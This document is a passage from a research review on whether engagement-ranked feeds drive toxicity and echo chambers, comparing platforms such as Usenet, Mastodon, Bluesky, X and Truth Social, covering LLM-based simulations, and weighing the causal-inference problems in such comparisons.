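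On all seven platforms, a user's posts with links to lower-quality sites drew more engagement, on average, than the same user's posts with links to better ones. Overall, posts linking to the lowest-quality sites drew about 7% more engagement than those linking to the best. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, and a separate check on Telegram channels gave a similar result. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that biased ranking can't fully explain the pattern, and that users may prefer what low-quality sites offer, such as novel, negative or moralising stories.

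This is good evidence for the narrow claim, but the effect is small. Log engagement was only about 0.01 SD lower for a site one SD higher in quality. The differences between platforms were barely distinguishable from chance, so the result on Mastodon doesn't show that removing ranking makes things worse. High-quality news also collected far more engagement in total, because people shared much more of it. The gap seems to come more from weak results for a few famous sites, including the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Reuters, than from the success of dubious ones. Paywalls don't explain this. Perhaps readers had already seen those stories elsewhere, but the study did not test that.

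X was the only one of the seven platforms with data on views. A user's low-quality links also got more views there, but link quality was only a fifth as strongly related to views as to engagement, so extra exposure can't fully explain the extra reactions. X's ranking may even have held low-quality links back, or the people who reshare them may have few followers.

The same person got more engagement for conservative news on platforms where most of the news was conservative, and for liberal news where most of it was liberal. Across the seven platforms, the correlation between a platform's average lean and the advantage of conservative news was 0.78. That is a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if the audience decides which side's news does well. Partisan sites also beat neutral ones on right-leaning platforms, but neutral sites did as well or better on left-leaning platforms,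 which counts against the idea that users everywhere reward partisanship.

All of this concerns engagement with news, which is different from polarisation. A low-quality site may be selling miracle cures rather than covering politics, and a liberal who likes an article in a liberal newspaper need not dislike conservatives. The method also can't control for differences between one person's posts. Someone may write an angrier comment above a dubious link than above a Reuters report, and readers may be reacting to the comment.

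### Toxic conversations since Usenet

In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms. The oldest came from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web and did not rank messages by predicted engagement. The Usenet comments run from 1989 to 2005, the year before Facebook introduced its News Feed, so News Feed can't have influenced how people behaved in them.

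The researchers counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity score was above 0.6. They had 25 sets of comments, most on a single topic such as news, politics, vaccines or climate change. The table gives the lowest and highest share of toxic comments among each platform's sets.

| Platform | Period | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 4–6% |
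| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 7–8% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1–9% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2–12% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 13% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 10–19% |

Discussions on Usenet were about as rude as those on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. On Voat, an imitation of Reddit with hardly any moderation, 19% of comments in news discussions were toxic, compared with 9% on Reddit. Differences in users and moderation explain that gap more easily than ranking does.

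In nearly all of the 25 sets, longer threads had a larger share of toxic comments. Only Usenet's politics group showed the opposite trend. This exception matters more than one in 25 usually would, because the group is one of only two collections of explicitly political talk from an unranked platform (the other is from Telegram). The group's overall toxicity was an ordinary 8%.

Long threads did not become steadily ruder as they went on. Avalle and colleagues suspect that disagreement makes threads both long and toxic. In four datasets, they could estimate some commenters' politics from the news outlets those commenters had liked, and the longer, more toxic threads had a wider mix of leanings. Toxicity also tended to be highest when comments were arriving fastest. But beyond the 0.6 threshold, more toxic comments did not get more likes. This doesn't fit the idea that hostility is always rewarded,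 although a ranking that gives weight to replies could still promote the post that set off the burst of comments.

Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, called toxic behaviour "a deeply rooted aspect of digital interactions" in Sapienza University of Rome's *Social media change, but the dynamics of online conversations remain*. Deeply rooted behaviour can still change, as Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) found in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, a study of nearly 500 million comments from Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, users of both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed, and after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. Wikipedia has no engagement-ranked feed, so ranking on the site can't have caused the reversal there. The political climate might have caused it, or habits that people brought from Facebook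 and Twitter.

### Camps of servers and platforms with one leaning

*Polarization in Decentralized Online Social Networks* (La Cava, Mandaglio and Tagarelli, 2023) looks for opposing camps on Mastodon using the blocks that administrators place on other servers. The researchers mapped 19,738 servers on Mastodon and compatible networks. A positive link meant that an unusually large number of one server's users followed people on another, and a negative link meant that one server had blocked the other. They then used an algorithm to search for groups with positive links inside them and negative links between them.

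It found three groups, with 189, 186 and 122 servers, and left more than 97% of servers outside any group. Other servers had blocked each server in the smallest group about 202 times on average, compared with about 13 times for a neutral server. The stated reasons often included hate speech, racism or harassment. Only about 2% of the neutral servers' friendly links led to this group.

The figure of 97% overstates how neutral the network was, because most servers are small. The three groups produced just over half of the posts that La Cava and colleagues counted over 12 weeks, mainly because one of them includes mastodon.social, the project's original server. But that group had little conflict with other servers. Few blocked its members, and four fifths of its friendly links went to neutral servers. The clearest division was therefore between most of the network and a shunned fringe. This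 shows that a network can split without engagement ranking, but administrators made this split on purpose, and a map of blocks doesn't show how left-wing and right-wing users feel about each other.

People can also separate by choosing different platforms. In *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem*, Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "echo platform" for a platform that works as one large echo chamber. They studied links posted on nine platforms around the 2020 US election, and scored each active user from −1 (extreme left) to +1 (extreme right) by averaging the leanings of the news sites they linked to. The variance of these scores shows how mixed a platform's users are.

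The variance in users' political leanings was 0.16 on Facebook and Twitter (a standard deviation of 0.4), 0.06 on Gab and Parler, and 0.04 on Reddit (a standard deviation of 0.2). Gab and Parler leaned right and Reddit leaned left. So two of the best-known engagement-ranked platforms had fairly mixed users, while vote-ranked Reddit looked like an echo platform, where most users share a leaning. But the Reddit data came from a single subreddit, r/Politics, and describe that community better than Reddit as a whole. Although their users were mixed, Facebook and Twitter were still divided, with one distinct cluster of users on the left and another on the right.

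Di Martino and colleagues attribute echo platforms to users' choices, moderation and business models that depend on engagement. Moderation can separate users by their politics. When Reddit banned r/The_Donald, a forum of nearly 800,000 Trump supporters, in June 2020, it removed many right-leaning users from the site, and some of the banned communities regrouped on sites where almost everyone agreed with them.

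The follow-up, *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2026), compared the 2020 and 2024 elections. On Twitter, the share of links to centre-left news sites fell from 48% to 34%, and the share to right-leaning sites rose. Bluesky's users were strongly left-leaning. The combined 2024 users of X and Bluesky had a spread of leanings that resembled that of Twitter alone in 2020. The news sites that drew the most engagement on Twitter in 2020 were more similar to those on Bluesky in 2024 (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those on X in 2024 (0.48).

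Platform sorting is the idea that people increasingly choose platforms that suit their politics. If this is happening, one platform can become less divided because one side has left, while the public stays as divided as before. However, the distributions were compared only by eye, and the X data for 2024 cover May to July and contain about a fiftieth as many links as the 2020 data.

Di Martino and colleagues also followed 6,786 people who were active on Twitter in both election years. In 2024, after four years on a ranked platform, about 96% of those on the left and 87% of those on the right were still on the same side, though they could have come to loathe the other side in that time. The researchers say their data don't support strong causal claims about why people sort themselves. Ranking could be one of the reasons, if some people left X because they disliked what its feed showed them.

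### Echo chambers among simulated users

Simulations let researchers study a simplified platform, since they can't rerun Twitter's history without a ranked feed. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to simulate a platform with 500 users, each with a persona based on a respondent in a large US election survey. Over 10,000 steps, randomly chosen users could write about a news story, repost a post or follow someone.

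The standard version included a simple popularity ranking, so it was not quite the platform without a recommender that the researchers' conclusion describes. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, and the software favoured strangers' posts with many reposts. The version that showed strangers' posts in reverse-chronological order instead matters more for this argument.

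To measure echo chambers, Larooij and Törnberg used the E–I index, which compares external ties (between political groups) with internal ties (within them):

E–I index = (external ties − internal ties) ÷ all ties

The measure runs from −1, when everyone follows only their own group, to 1, when everyone follows only other groups. The standard version averaged −0.84, so about 92 of every 100 follows stayed within a group. Chronological order did not reduce this share, but it did spread attention more evenly. The most-followed user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203. Strong partisans had a slight advantage in attention in the standard version, where partisanship and follower numbers had a correlation of 0.11. Chronological order increased that advantage, perhaps because extreme posts stand out more in an unfiltered feed.

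The echo chambers did not depend on popularity ranking. Larooij and Törnberg go further and suggest that the problems may lie in the basic architecture of social media. However, in another of their tests, changing the ranking to favour strangers' posts that showed empathy and reasoning brought a modest improvement. The index rose to −0.74, or about 87 follows in 100 within a group, and partisans lost much of their advantage.

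The simulated users are a bigger worry because GPT-4o-mini learned from text that people wrote, some of it presumably on ranked platforms. A simulated Democrat may therefore follow and repost much as Democrats did on Twitter, or as a caricature of a Democrat would. A chronological feed inside the simulation can't undo that. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that the models carry social biases and are hard to validate, and offer their findings as a starting point.

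Small design choices can also change a simulation's results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a different simulation, with 100 users whose opinions never changed. Making the starting network slightly more clustered by opinion raised the share of interactions between like-minded users from 46% to 54%, making them the majority. Showing users ten posts instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%. In a separate game about cooperation, rewriting the players' instructions in another format with the same meaning shifted the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points with one model and by about 1 point with another. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their standard simulation with two other models and got broadly the same results, which answers part of this concern.

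### Necessary causes and contributing causes

People were rude to each other on Usenet without a ranked feed, so ranking is not necessary for rudeness, and few serious critics claim it is. The Usenet threads don't show how much ranking adds to rudeness where it is used. Engagement ranking could still be a contributing cause, just as smoking causes a great many cases of lung cancer even though people who have never smoked also get it.

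In the audit of X with AI agents, the chronological feed's share of polarising posts was three quarters of the ranked feed's. People who blame users can cite this result, but so can people who blame ranking, since it means the ranked feed's share was about a third higher.

Evidence about what users prefer doesn't settle the matter either, because the case against ranking depends on those preferences. A feed that promotes whatever people react to will promote hostility only if people react to hostility, so finding that they also do so on Mastodon would confirm the first step of the critics' argument. The finding by Mosleh and colleagues that, without ranking, people react more to low-quality news therefore fits both views. Their data on what people saw on X are more useful for distinguishing the two, and they support the users-and-networks view, but only for low-quality news.

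A platform without engagement ranking can still amplify posts. On Mastodon, boosts and large followings can turn a slight preference for provocative posts into a large difference in reach. Larooij and Törnberg think the echo chambers in their study came from a loop in which reposts introduced users to new accounts, users followed the ones they liked, and those accounts supplied the next reposts. But reposting is also a design choice, so if it causes harm, a company that offers it is still partly responsible, even if its feed is chronological.

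Some evidence from simulations suggests that recommendations add to the polarisation users produce by themselves. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) compared a version in which posts reached only the author's own connections with versions that used recommendations. In these, the software connected more users to each other or showed posts to additional people, mostly choosing users with similar connections or opinions. Opinions ran from −1 to 1, and the researchers measured polarisation as their variance, which can't exceed 1 on this scale. Average polarisation and extremity were higher with recommendations, by up to 0.12.

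That is a sizeable difference on such a scale, but these recommendations used similarity rather than predicted engagement. They also led more people to read each post, so some of the increase may come from extra exposure of any kind. The doubts about simulated users also apply here.

How much ranking adds may also depend on the kind of platform. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) describes a simulation that tested chronological and popularity-based ranking on four platform structures, modelled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. The effect of ranking on information quality depended on the structure.

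In *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2020) found clear echo chambers on Facebook and Twitter but not on Reddit or Gab. They took this to support the idea that feed algorithms help create echo chambers. Several of the same researchers later worked on the echo-platform studies, which suggest instead that Gab may lack separate echo chambers because nearly all its users lean right, leaving no sizeable opposing group.

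## The view that comparing platforms cannot isolate the effect of ranking

A third group of researchers would expect reversals like the one over Gab from any comparison between platforms, because no two platforms differ only in their ranking. They take no position on whether engagement ranking is harmful, but they doubt that anyone can tell by comparing, say, X with Mastodon.

*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* argues that observation alone can't separate the effect of how a platform ranks posts from the effect of how it connects users, because every real platform does both. TikTok, for instance, combines engagement ranking with a design in which anyone's video can reach anyone else.

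### What goes into a gap between two platforms

The sceptics' case fits into a simple sum:

observed gap = effect of ranking + selection + everything else that differs

Selection is the part of the gap that exists because different people use the two platforms. "Everything else" includes moderation, the platform's size and age, the audience people think they are writing for, the political mix of users, and design features such as quote posts, which let users republish someone's post with their own comment.

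An example with invented numbers shows how far a good study can get. On Alpha, a platform with engagement ranking, 12 of every 100 political posts are hostile. On Beta, which has a reverse-chronological feed, 5 of every 100 are. All of Beta's users used to be on Alpha, and a researcher has their old posts, of which 9 in every 100 were hostile. The gap of 7 then splits in two:

12 − 5 = (12 − 9) + (9 − 5) = 3 + 4

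The difference of 3 hostile posts per 100 is due to selection, since the people who left Alpha were milder than those who stayed. The fall of 4 is a change in the same people, but ranking may not explain all of it, because Beta also has stricter moderators, no quote posts and few supporters of the other party. The table gives three sets of causes that would each produce this fall.

| What changed for the people who moved | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
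|---|---|---|---|
| No engagement ranking | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stricter moderation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| No quote posts | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fewer political opponents | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Total fall in hostile posts per 100** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

In case 3, losing the ranked feed made people slightly more hostile, but the other changes reduced hostility by more. The researcher's data would look the same in all three cases, so collecting more posts wouldn't help tell them apart.

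Finding that two platforms are equally hostile also doesn't prove that ranking has no effect. If Beta had hardly any moderators, the lack of moderation could add 4 hostile posts per 100 and hide a benefit of the chronological feed.

Even this sum may be too simple, because the effect of ranking can depend on the rest of the platform. The simulation in *Platform architecture* scored posts for quality from −1 to 1. On the network modelled on TikTok, switching from chronological order to popularity ranking cut the average quality of what users saw from 0.38 to 0.03. The same switch raised the average from 0.42 to 0.48 on the Twitter-like network and made no difference on the Reddit-like one. The users were simulated, and quality is not the same as hostility. But if real platforms behave at all like this, ranking has no single effect that could be extracted from a gap between X and Reddit.

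### Who chooses which platform and which feed

The best evidence of selection concerns academics, who are fairly easy to trace between platforms because most use their real names. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, matched 276,431 academics on Twitter/X against the 16.7 million Bluesky accounts they had collected by December 2024. They counted the 18% who had opened a Bluesky account as having moved.

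The 18% who moved differed considerably from those who stayed. In medicine and health 13.3% moved, compared with 31.3% in the arts and humanities. People with many followers and many posts were more likely to move than people who hardly used Twitter. Politically outspoken academics were also more likely to move. The researchers checked whether each person had posted about any of 14 political and social topics, and allowed for field, gender and how much the person tweeted. Posts about affirmative action, artificial intelligence and Twitter itself were the strongest predictors of a move, while people who had posted about economic growth were less likely to move. Posts about cooking, gardening or sport were much weaker predictors.

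The study recorded what people posted about, not their ideology, so it doesn't show whether the movers were angrier or which party they voted for. It does show that selection needn't make the newer platform look calmer. Politically outspoken people might write more hostile posts than average on any platform, which would hide any benefit of Bluesky's feeds.

The mix of users also changed over time. Until February 2024, people needed an invitation to join Bluesky. About half of the academics who moved there joined during that period, compared with roughly one in five of the general public who signed up. The academics who joined early had 59% more Twitter followers than those who joined later. Bluesky's default feed probably changed only three months after the platform opened to everyone, so a comparison of its early and later years would reflect both the change in users and the change in ranking.

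Differences in political mix also complicate comparisons between platforms. Salloum (2025), in *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*, found that on the most polarised topics the smaller side made up only 1–2% of the users involved. With so few users on one side, a low rate of quarrels between the two sides would be unsurprising under any ranking.

People also choose between feeds within a platform. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users of social media, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. Preferences also varied greatly with age, according to Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on the poll. If people acted on these preferences, comparing readers of the two feeds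 would partly mean comparing light users with heavy users, and one age group with another.

It is hard to tell whether heavy users choose ranked feeds because they like them or, as Sky TG24 suggests, come to appreciate them as they get used to them. If exposure creates the preference, a researcher who adjusts for that preference could remove part of the effect of ranking.

Many people stay with the default. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked active American users of X in July 2023 which feed they were on. They found that 76% used the ranked default and 24% used the chronological feed. By contrast, 46% of respondents to a YouGov survey said they preferred chronological order, although the two surveys covered different populations three years apart. The 24% presumably cared enough to change a setting, so they may differ from other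 users in ways that no survey measured.

### Blurred lines between ranked and unranked

A comparison also needs a baseline platform with little engagement ranking. Bluesky is a doubtful choice if most new users start on Discover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading only a ranked feed instead of only a chronological one adds 4 hostile posts per 100. Suppose also that 76% of X's users read the ranked feed, as in Gauthier's sample, that half of Bluesky's users read Discover, and that Discover ranks posts much as X does. Ranking then adds (0.76 − 0.50) × 4, or about 1 hostile post per 100, to the gap between the platforms. A researcher who treated X as fully ranked and Bluesky as fully chronological would estimate the effect of ranking at about a quarter of its real size.

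Mastodon's home feed is a better baseline, but the network is connected to a platform that ranks. *Fediverse Sharing* (2025) documents replies and likes between users of Mastodon and users of Threads, where the ranked feed dominates. Someone who has never opened a ranked feed can therefore get an angry reply from someone who has just been reading one.

Earlier exposure causes a similar problem. Many people join Mastodon or Bluesky after years on Twitter and bring their habits and often their contacts. Quelle and colleagues found that for every extra 10 percentage points in the share of old Twitter contacts that academics followed on their first day on Bluesky, they had 12.6% more active days afterwards. Bluesky's busiest academics thus tend to be people who rebuilt a network they had formed on a ranked platform. The effects of exposure may also last. In the trial by Gauthier and colleagues,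 turning X's ranked feed on changed some political opinions, but turning it off changed none.

Most academics who joined Bluesky also stayed on X. By early 2025, only 18.6% of them had deleted their X accounts, and those who had joined Bluesky were less likely to be inactive on X than those who hadn't (17.9% against 31.4%). If X's feed makes people who use both platforms feel worse about the other party, a survey of Bluesky users will pick up some of that effect, and the gap between the platforms will shrink. Comparisons of behaviour can err in the other direction. Someone with two accounts may chat on Bluesky and argue on X, which widens the gap even if neither feed has changed how hostile the person is overall.

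### Measuring two platforms with one yardstick

The larger companies are much less open with their data than Bluesky and Mastodon, so researchers usually can't measure both platforms equally well, although everything so far assumes they can. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), a study based on a survey and interviews with researchers, describes complicated applications, trouble getting credentials and tools of limited use. EU law now obliges large platforms to give researchers access to public data, but *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) notes that companies do so in very different ways, and that their definitions of public data often don't match the information environment researchers want to study.

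Unequal access to data can by itself create an apparent difference between platforms. If a researcher has every public post from Mastodon but only a selection of popular posts from X, and popular posts are angrier than average, X will look worse even if the two sets of users write identical things. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) keeps its estimates for each platform separate partly because access limits what researchers can collect. Even open data leave out a lot. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point out that ordinary data interfaces typically don't record passive views, such as posts that someone read without reacting. To find out what Bluesky users saw, and not only what they wrote or liked, researchers have to build their own version of the app and persuade people to use it.

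Classifiers add another error. Toxicity scores are comparable across platforms only if the classifier is equally accurate on each, and it may not be, because people write differently under different length limits and for different audiences. Ikram and Haig (2026), in *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?*, complain that researchers rarely test whether accuracy differs. They cite a finding that Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, scores German comments as more toxic than equivalent English ones, which would make a platform with more German speakers seem ruder.

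To see how much error this could cause, Ikram and Haig simulated platforms whose users had identical opinions, but distorted the opinion scores differently on each platform. An index that pooled the scores got the direction of public mood wrong on an average of 13.8 days out of 60. An index that corrected for the distortions was wrong on fewer than one day. They chose the settings to illustrate the danger, not to match any real platform, and when the distortions differed half as much, the pooled index was wrong on only 4.5 days. The problem may also be small in some cases. Ikram and Haig mention a study of 120 people who shared both their Facebook posts and their text messages, in which six of eight language models performed about equally well on the two.

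Another problem is the small number of platforms. A study may contain millions of posts, but if the question is how ranking affects a platform, each platform is arguably one observation. Suppose a study compares two ranked platforms with two chronological ones. There are six ways to pick two platforms out of four, so even if ranking had no effect, the two ranked platforms would be the two most hostile one time in six. With four of each, the chance of the equivalent result falls to one in 70. Few studies have that many platforms, and estimates from small sets are very imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.78 that Mosleh and colleagues found across seven platforms runs from about 0.07 to 0.97.

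Adding more platforms to the comparison would help less than it might seem. Ranked platforms are mostly large, old and funded by advertising, while chronological ones are mostly small and new, so extra cases would tend to repeat the same differences. Ikram and Haig avoid this problem by treating the four platforms in their planned study as fixed cases and making no claim about platforms in general. A study of X and Mastodon could sensibly do the same, but it would not give a general answer about ranking.

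### What each remedy removes and leaves

Researchers have ways around many of these problems, though each one deals with only part of the sum.

A within-user comparison follows the same people across platforms, as in the example of Alpha and Beta. It removes stable differences between people, such as a short temper or a taste for politics. It doesn't remove differences between the platforms in moderation, design, audience and political mix, or the effects of changes in people's lives between the two periods. It also doesn't show how people who never moved would have behaved if they had. Ikram and Haig cite a case in which members of the US Congress looked more extreme on Facebook than on Twitter, judged by the news sites they linked to. Both platforms used engagement ranking, so the same people can look different on two platforms even when neither is unranked. Studies of people who moved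 to Mastodon or Bluesky rely heavily on within-user comparisons, so their results are ambiguous in the same way.

Linking accounts across platforms is also hard. Only 53% of the academics whom Quelle and colleagues matched used the same username on both platforms. Searching by username would have missed nearly half of them, and people who keep the same username may not be typical.

When no users have switched platforms, researchers can match each user of one platform with a similar user of the other. This removes differences in the characteristics used for matching, but not in unmeasured ones. Quelle and colleagues used matching to study whether academics joined Bluesky because their contacts had. Academics whose contacts had just joined were much more likely to join themselves, but similar people tend to know each other and react to the same news. After matching on a long list of characteristics,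 the researchers attributed 62% of the apparent influence of one contact to such similarity, and up to 93% of the apparent influence of three or more. They warn that the matching probably missed some similarity. Selection could account for just as much of an unadjusted gap between X and Mastodon, and matching users would not remove the effect of the platforms' different moderators.

Before-and-after designs with a control group work best when one platform changes its ranking and a comparable group does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hostile posts rise from 8 to 11 per 100 on a platform that introduces engagement ranking, and from 7 to 9 per 100 on one that doesn't. The estimated effect is (11 − 8) − (9 − 7) = 1 extra hostile post per 100. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the platforms and any trend they share, such as a rise in hostility before an election. It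 does not remove the effects of anything else that happened to only one platform, and it assumes that hostile posts would otherwise have changed by the same amount on both.

Quelle and colleagues used a design of this kind when Brazil suspended X in August 2024. They compared academics outside Brazil who had Brazilian contacts with those who had none. Before the ban, the two groups were joining Bluesky at mostly parallel rates. Afterwards, those who followed Brazilians joined at a higher rate, which is good evidence that contacts matter. A sudden outside event like this helps with selection, but it isolates the effect of ranking only if nothing else changes. The ban would be a poor test of ranking because Brazilians lost X's audience, moderation and design along with its feed.

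A negative control is an outcome that ranking should not affect. If the people who moved to Beta wrote fewer hostile posts but also made fewer spelling mistakes, something besides ranking would be affecting their writing, since it is hard to see how a chronological feed would improve spelling. Perhaps people take more care in front of a new audience. This check can warn of an error but doesn't remove it. Finding no change in spelling would be only mildly reassuring, because moderation could reduce hostility without affecting spelling. Quelle and colleagues ran related checks on possible causes of moving. Posts about cooking and sport were much weaker predictors of moving than political posts, and when the researchers randomly shuffled which academics had contacts who moved, the apparent influence of contacts almost disappeared.

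Randomised feeds come closest to isolating ranking, because chance decides who gets which feed and everything else about the platform stays the same. Gauthier and colleagues paid X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Random assignment removes selection between the feeds, but smaller problems remain. About 89% of the participants whose browsers the researchers could check were on their assigned feed, so the measured effects are probably somewhat smaller than full compliance would have produced. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% against 20.9%), though the researchers found that this did not drive their results. Like the audit with AI agents, the trial tested X's whole feed, not just the order of posts. It also tested only X as it was in the summer of 2023, with the owner, users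 and ranking it had then.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues say researchers could run more such trials on open platforms, where they can build their own feeds and offer them to real users without a company's permission. They rate this approach highly for realism and fairly well for control. But participants have to opt in, which brings back some selection, and researchers can't change the parts of the platform that remain closed. Participants also keep talking to people outside the trial, and researchers can't repeat it with the same users and conversations.

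### What a trial on individuals can miss

A randomised trial removes most of the other differences between platforms by holding the platform constant. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that this also holds constant some of the effects people worry about. For example, friends' reshares carry the influence of ranked feeds into chronological ones, as they did for the control group in Twitter's own audit.

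Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the scale of such effects with an experiment on Facebook, in which users could share that they had voted and see how many others had. The message led to about 60,000 extra votes among people who saw it, and another 280,000 through their friends. A study that counted only the first group would have missed more than four fifths of the extra votes. The experiment measured turnout rather than hostility, and effects that spread through a network can also cancel out, but the example suggests it is risky to estimate the effect on society by multiplying a small individual effect by the number of users. *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a 2024 guide to field experiments, accepts that such experiments can't measure effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes.

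Comparing whole platforms includes these platform-wide effects. On Mastodon, nearly everyone has a chronological home feed, and people who write posts have had time to adapt to it. But sceptics can fairly answer that the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because platforms also differ in moderation and other ways.

But ranking may have caused some of the "everything else" that their sum treats as separate from it. Suppose many left-leaning people quit X because its ranked feed annoyed them. X's political mix would then be partly a result of ranking, and a researcher who adjusted for it would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure. The same goes for who follows whom and how people have learned to post. Researchers need each platform's history to tell which of these differences came before the ranking and which resulted from it, because a snapshot of two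 platforms can't show the order.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues want researchers to combine methods that rest on different assumptions, so that one bad assumption can't explain every result. They don't conclude that observational comparisons are sound. They also recommend experiments that change the feeds of whole groups of connected people at once, which would detect effects that spread between friends. But this brings back the problem of small samples. If 10,000 users belong to 20 communities, and the members of each community behave much alike, the experiment has little more statistical power than one with 20 people.

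## Are calmer platforms calmer because of their ranking or their users?

Comparing platforms can rule out other explanations even if it can't isolate the effect of ranking. Some researchers compare everyone on one platform with everyone on another. Others follow the same people from Twitter to a rival, which is a better test of whether calm platforms simply attract calm people.

### Comparisons of whole platforms

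Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, analysed more than 100 million posts and interactions by over a million users. This is the published version of their 2020 paper on echo chambers. They scored each user's leaning on a topic from −1 to +1, then compared it with the average score of the user's contacts. On Facebook and Twitter, the two scores rose together, as one would expect in echo chambers. On Reddit, nearly all users and their contacts leaned left, and on Gab nearly all leaned right.

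This measure can miss an echo platform. Suppose every user scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and replies to others at random. Everyone's contacts then average about 0.7, so a user's own score doesn't predict their contacts' scores. The measure therefore shows no clustering, even though nobody on the platform meets a left-wing user. Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge that on Reddit and Gab they may have been looking inside a single echo chamber.

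The main comparison by Cinelli's team also set abortion on Twitter against vaccines on Facebook, politics on Reddit and everything on Gab. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Who Talks to Whom* that the data covered periods from 14 days to seven years. To deal with the difference in topics, Cinelli's team compared news consumption on Facebook and Reddit, and Facebook was still more segregated. But the team scored Facebook users by the pages whose posts those users liked, and connected users who had commented on the same post. People who visit only the pages of outlets they agree with will cluster under this measure whatever order their feed is in. Some of the gap could therefore come from how Facebook organises news into pages.

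Li and Chen kept the topic and month the same across platforms by collecting posts from 30 May to 30 June 2024 that mentioned Biden or Trump, along with the surrounding conversations. The posts came from Bluesky, Truth Social and mastodon.social, Mastodon's largest server. The networks had about 138,000 users on Bluesky, 206,000 on Truth Social and 19,000 on Mastodon. Li and Chen studied replies because a repost usually signals agreement, while a reply may express disagreement.

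The researchers first checked whether the most influential users also wrote the most typical posts. They measured influence with PageRank, an algorithm that scores users higher when other influential users reply to them, and used a similar algorithm to score how closely each post's wording resembled everyone else's. On Truth Social, nearly all of the 20 most influential users were in the top quarter for typicality, which suggests that a few prominent people and the crowd were repeating the same things. On Bluesky and Mastodon, influential users were spread much more evenly across the range of typicality.

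The software's typicality ratings are fairly unreliable, though. One of the researchers sorted 60 posts from each platform into high, medium and low typicality without seeing the software's ratings. The two sets of ratings matched for 67% of posts from Truth Social, 58% from Mastodon and 40% from Bluesky. Guessing would give 33%. Bluesky's apparent diversity on this measure may therefore be mostly noise.

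For the second measure, Li and Chen looked for groups of users who mainly replied to each other, and had a language model rate the political leaning of their posts. The large groups on Truth Social leaned heavily to the right. Those on Mastodon covered most of the political spectrum, and those on Bluesky clustered around the centre.

They also calculated modularity, a standard score for how separate the groups in a network are. It was 0.25 on Mastodon, 0.21 on Bluesky and 0.06 on Truth Social. Truth Social scored low because most of its users belonged to one densely connected group around Trump, so this score alone would make it look like the least divided of the three.

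The political ratings look doubtful outside Truth Social. They put Mastodon slightly right of centre and Bluesky at the centre, although studies of the news sites Bluesky users link to place those users clearly on the left. One possible reason is that the model's instructions classed criticism of Biden as right-wing, so left-wing users who attacked him over Gaza could have counted as conservatives. Li and Chen also found that the model often assigned a leaning to posts that human coders thought contained too little information to judge.

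The third measure simulated how far a message might travel. Each simulated walk started from a random user and moved through the reply network for up to 25 steps, favouring users of similar leaning (a weight of 0.7, against 0.3 for dissimilar ones). On Truth Social, walks that started from right-leaning users mostly reached other right-leaning users. Walks on Mastodon reached a wider range, and those on Bluesky ended near the centre. The average leaning of the users reached hardly changed when Li and Chen removed almost all of the preference for similar users, which suggests that the walks mainly show who is on each platform.

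Echo chambers were weaker on Bluesky and Mastodon than on Truth Social, but this is poor evidence about the effect of ranking. Trump launched Truth Social largely for his supporters after Twitter banned him, and a platform with few of his opponents can't have much conversation between the parties, whatever kind of feed it uses. Li and Chen held the topic and month constant, which ruled out that the contrast came from people discussing different events. But they didn't measure the effect of ranking on any of the three platforms, and Truth Social's one-sided membership is enough to explain most of what they found.

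#### Conservatives on Truth Social and Reddit

Another way to account for one-sided membership is to compare users on the same side. Wang, Abdellatif and colleagues (2026), in *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates*, compared Truth Social with three conservative subreddits, r/Conservative, r/conservatives and r/Republican, from February to October 2022. Truth Social had more posts about grievances, such as the investigations of Trump, while the subreddits had more about abortion, energy and the economy. Toxicity was higher on the subreddits. A one-sided platform can therefore be less toxic than one-sided communities on a mixed platform, even when its users post more about grievances.

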